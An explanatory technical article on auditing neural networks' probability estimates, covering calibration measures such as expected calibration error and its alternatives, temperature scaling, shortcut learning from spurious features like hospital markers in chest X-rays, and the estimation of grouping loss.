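# Auditing neural networks' probability estimates for calibration and shortcuts

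## What a network's probability means and what an error rate leaves out

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions come true. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Neural networks output probabilities with almost every prediction. An image classifier computes one for each label it could assign, and a language model computes one for each word it could write next.

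People use a network's probabilities to decide when to rely on it. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave the example of a program that reads the dollar amounts on checks. If no reading reaches a set probability, handing the check to a clerk may cost less than risking the wrong sum. This rule works only if the probabilities are sound, so an audit looks for two faults. The probabilities may be too high or too low in ways that the network's error rate does not reveal. They may also be right only because the network has picked up an accidental feature of its data that happens to go with the answer, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray.

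### Posterior, score and calibrated score

Take a network that examines chest X-rays for pneumonia. Let X be the scan, and let Y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

- The **posterior probability**, Q = P(Y=1 | X), is the true probability of illness given everything in the scan: the share of ill patients among all those whose scans look exactly like this one.
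- The **confidence score**, S = f(X), is the number that the network outputs.
- The **calibrated score**, C = P(Y=1 | S), is the share of ill patients among all those to whom the network gives the same score.

When the network gives a patient a probability of illness above one half, it classifies the patient as ill, and that probability is its confidence in the classification. The network is calibrated if, for every probability it gives, the fraction of patients with that score who are ill equals the score.

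Even when a classifier is calibrated, S can differ from Q, because C is only the average of Q over everyone who shares a score (C = E[Q | S]). For example, if a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, then 60% of them have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. Perez-Lebel and colleagues attribute the frequent confusion between C and Q partly to loose vocabulary, since some papers use "posterior probability" for both the network's output and the true probability.

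C can be found by counting, but Q cannot, because each patient is either ill or well and hardly any two scans are alike. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, treat the true probability as a long-run frequency and point out that no experiment can confirm that a classifier's outputs equal it. An auditor can only compare scores with observed frequencies in groups of cases. The usual summary of that comparison is the expected calibration error.

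Suppose now that the pneumonia network gives a score of 0.80 to 1,000 scans from two hospitals, and so calls all 1,000 patients ill.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill | Score | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 475 | 95% | 0.80 | 25 |
| Hospital B | 500 | 325 | 65% | 0.80 | 175 |
| Together | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0.80 | 200 |

The score looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled figures, but it is 15 points too low at hospital A and 15 points too high at hospital B. If a doctor at B treats everyone with this score, 35 in every hundred will be healthy, not the 20 the doctor expects.

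The problem doesn't show up in the pooled error rate of 20%. A better network that scored A's patients at 0.95 and B's at 0.65 would still classify everyone as ill and make the same 200 mistakes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Their classifier makes the best possible decisions, and its two scores, 0.2 and 0.7, both match the outcomes on average, yet the score differs from the posterior probability at every input. The decisions are still optimal because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold a score falls, and S and Q always fall on the same side. The remaining error in such a classifier's scores is its grouping loss.

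### Why training pushes scores towards the posterior

A network's outputs have something to do with probabilities because of the penalty that training minimises. Consider the squared error, (S − Y)². For patients with a given scan X, its expected value is

E[(S − Y)² | X] = (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q).

The last term is the randomness of the illness itself, and the network has no influence on it. The other term is smallest when S = Q. The log-loss leads to the same place. Its expected value is −Q log S − (1 − Q) log(1 − S), and setting the slope to zero again gives S = Q. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probability. (The squared error, in this role, goes by the name of Brier score.)

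Duda and Hart showed in 1973 that, for two classes, training a classifier to minimize squared error makes its outputs estimate the probability of each class. Richard and Lippmann gave short proofs for any number of classes, covering both squared error and cross-entropy. An output of 0.6 may just mean that the classes overlap, but by their account many researchers at the time still read outputs between zero and one as a sign of unfinished training.

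In the X-ray example, the average squared error is 0.16 when the network's score is 0.80 at both hospitals. It falls to 0.1375 when the score is 0.95 at hospital A and 0.65 at hospital B. Training therefore rewards the network for telling the hospitals apart, even though no diagnosis changes.

The proofs assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent Q. Richard and Lippmann tested networks without these guarantees on artificial problems with a single input, where they knew the true probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class and 24 hidden units, a small network's outputs followed the true curve closely. The match worsened when they cut the examples to 3,000 and then 1,000, or the hidden units to 12 and then 4. It was worst for rare inputs, because mistakes there add little to the total penalty.

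More data does not always improve calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the other between −1 and 3, and both are equally common. The posterior probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. A smooth curve cannot follow these steps. The curve with the lowest log-loss is badly miscalibrated, even though the model could have been perfectly calibrated by outputting 0.5 everywhere, which would not distinguish the classes at all.

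Błasiok and colleagues prove that a network is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its scores (turning every 0.8 into 0.7, for instance) would lower its expected loss on the population. Deep networks can learn such relabellings with a few extra layers, so after long training on plenty of data, few that would lower the loss should remain. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many recent networks are well calibrated, and why an earlier generation of image classifiers was not. Those classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, which minimised the loss on the training examples but not on new ones.

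However, a relabelling uses only the score. In the X-ray example, replacing 0.80 with any other number makes the average penalty worse, because it changes the predictions for both hospitals by the same amount. The network can pass this test and still have probabilities that are 15 percentage points off for every group of patients a doctor would care about.

### What a language model's probabilities refer to

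Language models go through the same kind of training, but they learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-loss pushes each probability towards the chance that the token comes next in the training text, which can differ from the chance that the resulting sentence is true.

The probability a language model gives to a piece of text is sometimes nearly the same as its confidence in an answer. In a multiple-choice question, the letter A, B, C or D is the whole answer, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, are often calibrated on that letter. If the same model is asked an open question, such as what the capital of France is, it divides its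 probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so none of these probabilities alone is its confidence in Paris.

The total probability of an answer's different wordings may still not match the probability of the event. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, where two kinds of model would both give "heads" a probability other than 0.6. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as people do in its training texts, which depends on what they bother to report. A model that aims at the best single guess should put all its probability on heads, the more likely result. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless one trains a separate estimator, the model should write the probability out as part of its answer. This is debatable, since Nakkiran and colleagues find that repeated answers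 from base models, grouped by meaning, often do yield calibrated figures. To keep such quantities distinct, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses separate symbols for the probability of a token, the probability of a complete phrase, a percentage printed in the text and the reference posterior. For free-form answers, working out one of these from another is a separate problem.

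### Shortcuts and spurious features

The X-ray calculation showed that training rewards a network for recognising the hospital. Whether that is a fault depends on where people will use the network. A **spurious feature** predicts the label in the data at hand, but its link to the label does not hold elsewhere. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. The data can contain a spurious feature that a particular network never uses.

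*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut" and grouped under it failures that researchers had discussed as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. A test set from the same source as the training data has the same arrangement, so all three rules pass it.

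In a well-documented real case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network could identify the hospital from the scan in more than 99.9% of cases at these two systems.

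Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on scans from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so a good part of the pooled result must have come from telling the hospitals apart. On scans from Indiana, which were not in its training data, it scored 0.815, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885 because the set held only 39 pneumonia cases. A controlled experiment makes this explanation more convincing. The researchers kept the overall pneumonia rate in the training data fixed and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Training with a roughly tenfold difference in rate between the hospitals improved results on the pool but not on the Indiana scans.

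The same pattern appears in COVID-19 detection. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on scans from new hospital systems, and that performance still dropped substantially when the training scans all came from a single region.

In a pool of Mount Sinai and NIH scans, the hospital a scan came from is real evidence about the patient, so the posterior probability Q for that pool depends on it. A network that recovered Q perfectly would therefore use the marks that identify the hospital. Because Q is always defined for a particular population, a score can be correct for one population while depending on a feature that is no longer predictive in the next.

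### Three questions for an audit

An auditor therefore has to find out how often the network is wrong, whether its scores match the outcomes, and what the scores depend on. A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others.

A network that gives every patient the overall illness rate, regardless of the scan, is calibrated but cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. If one network gives the 1,000 X-ray patients a score of 0.80 and another gives them 0.99, both have a 20% error rate, but the second network's scores are 19 percentage points too high.

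A model with low error and good calibration can also rely heavily on superficial cues. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) fine-tuned five language models of the BERT generation to classify texts. On AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, every model had an expected calibration error of about 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of predictions relied on words flagged as shortcuts. The method flags a word if it weighs heavily in the prediction and is strongly associated with the label in the dataset. This includes legitimate evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review, so the percentages are probably too high. The paper also concludes that better calibrated models use more shortcuts. But calibration error was a poor guide to shortcut use in either direction, since on a dataset of hateful tweets it ranged from 0.36 to 0.48 and over 91% of predictions were still flagged.

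A network that uses no shortcuts can still give wrong probabilities. Suppose a network looks only at the lungs and was trained on a collection in which half the patients were ill. In a clinic where 10% are ill, and where the disease looks the same on a scan, its score of 0.80 should be about 0.31. Richard and Lippmann describe a correction that divides each class's output by that class's rate in the training data, multiplies it by the class's rate in the clinic, and rescales the results to sum to one.

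For the two hospitals, the counts give the error rate and show the mismatch between scores and outcomes, but not which features of the scans the network uses. Its scores may depend only on how cloudy the lungs are, and the same cloudiness may mean pneumonia more often at A than at B. Or the scores may depend on a label that marks scans from portable machines, which A reserves for its sickest patients and B uses for nearly everyone. Both networks could produce the same table, but covering the label would change the scores only for the network that uses it.

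## Measuring calibration when correct labels exist

When every test case has a correct label, an auditor can check a network's scores by counting. Suppose the developers retrain the pneumonia network, and an auditor wants to know whether its new scores match the outcomes.

The auditor first chooses the population, because the result will hold only for patients like those in the test. If the network will read scans from emergency departments, the test needs a random sample of those scans, with the same illness rate and mix of machines found there.

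The second step is to hold out test scans that nobody has used to train the network or to choose between its versions, because a network can be right almost every time on scans it has already fitted. An auditor who also wants to adjust the scores needs a separate set of held-out scans to fit the adjustment. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) set aside 20% of a standard image test set to fit such an adjustment and measured calibration on the other 80%. The counting also assumes that each case has one correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) finds this assumption in all the usual adjustment methods.

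### Top-label, classwise and joint calibration

The auditor then has to decide which kind of calibration to claim. For example, a network might assign a scan probabilities of 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.3 for another lung disease and 0.1 for healthy lungs.

- **Top-label calibration** concerns only the label with the highest probability. Of all the scans whose highest probability is 0.6, the network should label 60% correctly.
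- **Classwise calibration** takes each label separately. Of all the scans that get 0.3 for another lung disease, 30% should show one, and the same should hold for every label and every probability.
- **Joint calibration** concerns the whole list. Of all the scans that get exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 60% should show pneumonia, 30% another disease and 10% healthy lungs.

A network's confidence can match its accuracy overall without matching it for each predicted class. Suppose a network predicts "pneumonia" with probability 0.6 on 100 scans and is right on 70, and predicts "healthy" with probability 0.6 on another 100 and is right on 50. It is right on 120 of the 200 scans, or 60%, but half of the patients it calls healthy are ill.

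Joint calibration implies the other two. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, prefer it when some labels carry more risk than others, because a decision may then depend on every probability in the list. It is also the hardest to check, because hardly any two cases get similar lists when there are many labels. Most published figures are therefore for top-label calibration.

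For a network that predicts only illness or health, classwise and joint calibration are the same, because the probability of illness determines the probability of health. Top-label calibration is still weaker, because it pools patients given a 0.8 probability of illness with patients given a 0.8 probability of health. A doctor who treats only the first group should ask for the probability of illness itself to be checked.

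### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 held-out scans and, to keep the arithmetic short, the network's confidence in its chosen label takes only three values.

| Confidence | Scans | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of scans × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
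| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 0.77 | | 0.065 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy column against the confidence column. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, but this network's all lie below it, so it is overconfident throughout. Real scores rarely repeat, so the auditor sorts them into bins and plots one average per bin. The bins can be equally wide or hold equal numbers of cases, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds. A histogram of the scores underneath shows these counts.

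The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Here it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065, so confidence and accuracy differ by 6.5 percentage points on average. In high-risk uses the largest gap may matter more. Guo and colleagues' name for it is the maximum calibration error, and here it is 0.10.

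A different 1,000 scans would have given a different ECE, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. The auditor can bootstrap one by drawing 1,000 scans at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculating the ECE, and doing this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.04 to 0.09. The gaps at each predicted probability are less certain. With 200 scans at 0.60, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.035, so the gap of 0.05 there could well be due to chance. The gap of 0.10 at 0.80 is almost four standard errors.

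An audit should also report accuracy and a proper score alongside the ECE, because a useless network can have an ECE of zero. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a network gives every patient a 0.40 probability of illness. All its predictions fall in one bin and match the observed rate, so its ECE is zero, but it calls everyone healthy and misses all 400 cases. Its accuracy is 60%, and its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.24. The pneumonia network has a worse ECE, but its accuracy is 77% and its Brier score is 0.162. Accuracy does not reflect overconfidence, but the Brier score does, because it combines the calibration error with a term for how well the scores separate the ill from the healthy.

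### Two biases of binning

Binning can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.76 to 100 scans and is right on 86 of them, and assigns 0.84 to another 100 and is right on 74. Each score is off by ten points. But a bin from 0.75 to 0.85 holds all 200 scans, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. This bias can only make the ECE too low. Narrower bins would separate the two scores.

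Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If a perfectly calibrated network has a bin of 100 cases with scores near 0.8, about 80 will be correct. The observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 and differs from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. Because the ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance differences cannot cancel, and a network with ten such bins will have an ECE of about 0.03 even though its true error is zero. Reducing that to 0.01 requires about 1,000 cases per bin.

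These errors are large compared with the calibration error being estimated. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) built test problems with known calibration errors from 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, and the median true calibration error was 0.012.

Narrower bins reduce the first bias and increase the second. The noise also depends on accuracy, since measured accuracy fluctuates more in a bin where the network is right half the time than in one where it is right 95% of the time. These effects can make comparisons between networks misleading. Minderer and colleagues adjusted a set of related image classifiers for average overconfidence and plotted each one's ECE against its error rate. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. A comparison of two networks' ECEs should therefore use the same test cases and the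 same bins, and its result should hold when the number of bins changes.

A simulation can show how much of an ECE is noise. The auditor keeps the network's scores and replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that a prediction scored 0.80 is correct with probability 0.80. The ECE on these outcomes is what a perfectly calibrated network would have. For the 1,000 scans above, it averages about 0.015, far below the observed 0.065.

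*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known result that if a network's scores can take any value in some interval, no estimator of its calibration error is accurate for every possible population, however large the sample. Scores that vary continuously almost never repeat, so the data cannot rule out that the true frequency jumps up and down between one score and the next. Newer measures either assume that cases with similar scores have similar true frequencies or measure something slightly different from the ECE.

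### Alternatives to fixed bins

**Smoothing.** Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. It first computes each case's residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. At each score, it averages the residuals of nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then averages the absolute values of these local averages over all cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method avoids an arbitrary choice of window width by setting the width equal to the resulting error, so worse-calibrated networks get wider windows.

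Smoothing suits an auditor who wants a curve and a single number without choosing bins. It also prevents tiny changes in the scores from changing the result abruptly, which can happen with bins when a score moves from 0.799 to 0.801 and switches bins. In practice the curve may look much like the ordinary diagram. The two mostly agreed in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026). *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes the smoothed plot for leaving out sharpness (roughly, how informative the scores are), which made two methods of adjusting scores hard to compare.

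**Learning a correction.** If a network is calibrated, mapping its scores to other values cannot lower its expected loss. The amount by which the best mapping lowers the loss can therefore serve as a measure of miscalibration. In the X-ray example, replacing 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 with 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 lowers the Brier score from 0.16225 to 0.1575. The difference, 0.00475, is the weighted average of the squared gaps between the old and new scores.

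Berta and colleagues extend this idea to the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. Their method learns a correction g from four-fifths of the test data and applies it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every case has had its turn. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a score S, the estimate is the average of

sign(g(S) − S) × (Y − S).

The correction g only has to get the direction right. Whether g lowers 0.80 to 0.70 or only to 0.79, the sign is negative and the 300 scans at 0.80 contribute an average gap of 0.10. If g gets the direction wrong, the estimate falls. Because g is tested on different cases from those used to fit it, noise in g cannot push the estimate above the true error on average.

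The researchers compared 17 estimators on the yes-or-no problems. For the ordinary ECE, their default version was more accurate than smooth ECE but no better than a binned ECE with equal numbers of cases per bin, so a carefully binned ECE is still a reasonable choice with two labels. The new method had a clear advantage with three or more labels, where it was the most accurate of five estimators. It overestimated the error in only 5% to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for the existing kernel method, though it typically recovered just over 70% of the true error. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. However, the "true" probabilities in these problems came from another model, which Berta and colleagues had fitted to the classifiers' real results.

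**Comparing neighbours.** Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE sorts the cases by score and multiplies each residual by the next one in line:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ₊₁).

Two neighbours have almost the same score, so if the network is overconfident at that level, both residuals tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. If the network is calibrated, the residuals are independent noise and the products average to zero. This method doesn't require choosing a bin or a window. The expected value of the average product is never above the average squared gap between the score and the true frequency, and it approaches that value as the sample grows, provided the true frequency does not change sharply from one score to the next.

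This measure has a test for perfect calibration that is valid for any sample of four or more cases, but the test has low sensitivity. For 1,000 scans with scores close to those in the table, the statistic would have to exceed about 0.020 at the 5% level, and its expected value is only about 0.005, so the test would probably miss an error that is obvious from the bootstrap interval. The test is more useful with tens of thousands of cases, or where the direction of the error changes with the score.

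**Truthful measures.** A forecaster can also lower her ECE by reporting less accurate probabilities, which is a problem when people compete on the ECE or tune a network to lower it. For example, a forecaster might know the true probability in each of 1,000 cases, with these probabilities spread between one third and two thirds. If she reports them, and they fall into ten bins of 100, noise alone gives her an ECE of about 0.04. If she reports 0.5 every time, all the cases fall into one bin, the noise averages out, and her ECE is about 0.01. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all the predictions with their average never increases the error measured by any earlier calibration measure they consider.

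A truthful measure, like a proper scoring rule, is lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Squared error is truthful, but it does not measure calibration, since it stays above zero for a calibrated forecaster whenever the outcomes are uncertain. Hartline and colleagues' averaged two-bin calibration error is truthful and does measure calibration. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it splits the scores into two bins, sums the residuals in each bin, adds the squares of the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of cases. It then averages the results over all cut-offs.

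For the X-ray network, the residuals sum to −10, −30 and −25 in the three groups. A cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80 gives 10² + 55² = 3,125, and one below 0.60 gives 65² = 4,225. The average over all cut-offs, divided by a million, is 0.0037.

The measure is truthful because it does not divide by the size of each bin. Noise therefore adds the same expected amount to the score, about 0.00016 in this example, whatever the forecaster reports, so bunching predictions together does not improve the expected score. The score is harder to interpret than an ECE because it is not an average gap in percentage points, but the measure is the better choice when someone will select or reward forecasters by their score.

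Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose another measure, the conditional kernel calibration error, for ranking several networks with many labels. They argue that a sensitive enough test may reject every sophisticated model, so it is more useful to ask which model is closest to calibrated. They also argue that the ECE can rank networks in the wrong order because it depends on how often each network uses each score. Their measure compares the labels that occur when a network gives a particular list of probabilities with the labels that the list predicts, and it also uses data from similar lists. In their experiments, it ranked models more consistently.

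### From overconfident networks to better calibrated ones

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks on six image datasets and four document datasets. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%, measured with 15 equally wide bins. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

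To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time. Calibration got worse when they added layers, made the layers wider, or weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They proposed, without claiming to have proved it, that once a large network has fitted nearly all its training images, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log-loss on those images rose.

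Their remedy was **temperature scaling**. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a number for each label, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. The probabilities move closer together as T rises and further apart as it falls. After training, the developer freezes the network and finds the T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out cases, which takes a fraction of a second. Dividing every logit by T doesn't change their order, so the network's predicted labels and accuracy stay the same.

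Adjusting this one number lowered the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a correction with over 10,000 adjustable numbers on this task, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration was uniform overconfidence.

If the pneumonia network shows the same pattern on a separate held-out sample, the best temperature is about 1.4. The network's three scores become 0.57, 0.73 and 0.89, close to the accuracies of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The ECE falls from 0.065 to about 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.158, while accuracy stays at 77%.

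In 2021 Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Among the best were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, the sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Their advantage remained after temperature scaling, so it was not due only to avoiding uniform overconfidence.

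Model size did not explain the difference, since larger models within a family were usually slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data did not explain it either. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when the network was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they infer this by ruling out other explanations, and the families differ in other ways too.

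To see whether a slightly better ECE is worth having, they also compared two models from one family. The first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. In a simulation, users could set aside low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty each. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless users set aside more than 70% of the predictions.

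*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found instead that current models are consistently underconfident on data like their training data, so correcting their scores would usually take a temperature below 1. Minderer and colleagues called CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, well calibrated for its accuracy, while *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a later study that found it miscalibrated when it sorts images into categories without further training. Both may be right, because the first judgement is relative to other models of similar accuracy. On artificial data, Grefsrud and colleagues found that all six methods they tried, four of them based on neural networks, were reasonably well calibrated. A network's age or type is therefore a poor guide to its calibration, and even telling whether it is overconfident or underconfident requires a test on the population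 in question.

### What adjusting the scores leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling is one of many methods that adjust the scores of a finished network. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark that compares many of these methods on tabular and image data, says that they all base the correction only on the frozen network's predictions. The correction therefore works even when the auditor cannot see inside the network, but it has no access to the scan.

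Two patients with the same score before the correction therefore have the same score after it. The earlier version of the network gave 0.80 to patients from both hospital A and hospital B, and no temperature could have given those two groups different scores. A correction also depends on the population that supplied the held-out cases. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that such corrections help less as the data differ more from that population, and in extreme cases make calibration worse.

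Temperature scaling also does not change which features the network uses. Suppose a text label in the corner of scans from portable machines adds 1.4 to the logit for pneumonia. On a scan that would otherwise score 0.50, the label raises the score to 0.80. With a temperature of 1.4, the label adds 1.0 to the logit and raises the score to 0.73. The scores may now match the outcomes across the test population, but the label still raises the predicted probability of pneumonia for that scan by 23 percentage points.

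## Finding groups hidden behind the same score

A calibration check sorts cases only by their score. Every patient at hospitals A and B got 0.80, so the network's opposite errors at the two hospitals cancelled out in the pooled figures. An auditor can work out how much such groups add to a network's penalty, search for groups that nobody has named, and correct each group's scores separately.

### Three parts of a proper score

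Statisticians can split the expected value of any proper scoring rule into three parts. For the squared error the split is

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

where S is the network's score, C the share of ill patients among everyone with that score, and Q the posterior probability. The cross terms vanish because C is the average of Q over the patients who share a score.

- The **calibration loss**, E[(S − C)²], is the squared gap between the score and the outcome rate at that score. A reliability diagram shows this gap.
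- The **grouping loss**, E[(C − Q)²], is the variance of the posterior probability among cases with the same score.
- The **irreducible loss**, E[Q(1 − Q)], is the randomness that would remain if the network reported Q exactly.

In the X-ray example, suppose a patient's chances depend only on the hospital, so that Q is 0.95 for everyone at A and 0.65 for everyone at B. The calibration loss is zero, because 0.80 matches the pooled rate. The gap between C and Q is 0.15 at both hospitals, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.1375. The three parts add up to 0.16, the network's Brier score. If the chances also depend on other things in the scan, Q varies within each hospital too, and the grouping loss is larger than 0.0225.

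These figures use only the probability of illness. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum the squared errors over all labels, which doubles each figure when there are two labels, so the grouping loss here is 0.045 on their scale. The log-loss splits in the same way, but with a different measure of distance in place of squared differences.

The Brier score alone does not show how much of the penalty a better network could avoid. A Brier score of 0.15 might be nearly all irreducible or nearly all avoidable. Recalibrating the network's scores does not show this either, because temperature scaling and similar methods can remove only the calibration loss. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcome rates, can even increase the grouping loss when it merges a range of scores into one value.

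### Estimating a lower bound

Nobody can observe Q for a single patient. But the share of ill patients in any region of similar scans is an estimate of the average Q in that region. If two regions with the same score have different outcome rates, Q must vary at that score, and the variance between regions is part of the grouping loss. The rest is the variance within regions, which stays unknown but cannot be negative. So the variance between regions is a lower bound. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate it in five steps:

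1. Sort the cases into bins by score, as for a reliability diagram.
2. Split the cases in two. On the first part, fit a decision tree within each bin. The tree divides the cases by a series of thresholds, chosen so that the outcome rates on either side differ as much as possible. Its inputs are the activations of the network's penultimate layer, the last internal description of the image before the scores.
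3. On the second part, calculate the outcome rate in each region and its squared distance from the rate for the whole bin. Average these squares, weighting each region by its size.
4. Subtract the amount that chance alone would contribute.
5. Subtract the amount that comes from the width of the bin.

If the tree separates the two hospitals perfectly, the third step gives an estimate of 0.0225 for the 1,000 scans. If instead each region holds 80% of one hospital's scans and 20% of the other's, the regions' rates are 0.89 and 0.71, and the estimate is 0.09² = 0.0081. This is still a valid lower bound, but it misses almost two thirds of the grouping loss.

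The noise correction matters most when the regions are small. With two regions of 500 scans, it is about 0.0001. If Q were exactly 0.80 for every patient and the tree cut the scans into 80 regions of about 12 each, the observed rates would still vary by chance and produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.013, more than half of the real loss in the hospital example.

Wide bins also bias the estimated grouping loss upwards. In a bin that runs from 0.5 to 1, with scores spread evenly across it, even a perfect network's posterior probabilities have a variance of about 0.021, because patients scored 0.55 are ill less often than patients scored 0.95. To correct for this, the researchers fit a smooth curve of outcome rates against scores and subtract the curve's variance within each bin. Binning has the opposite effect on the estimated calibration loss, which it biases downwards.

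In simulations with known posterior probabilities, the estimate without the two corrections was far above the true grouping loss. With them, it was close to but below the true value, provided the regions were small enough. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about 15 bins and about a dozen cases per region.

The method was tested on 15 image classifiers, including ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It detected little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The same effect appeared on artificially corrupted photographs.

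Isotonic regression corrected a small ConvNeXt's calibration overall on ImageNet-R, but the model was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Accuracy was also a poor guide to grouping loss, since a Vision Transformer only slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt had a lower estimated loss. After looking at the images, the researchers thought the regions differed in realism and type of rendition.

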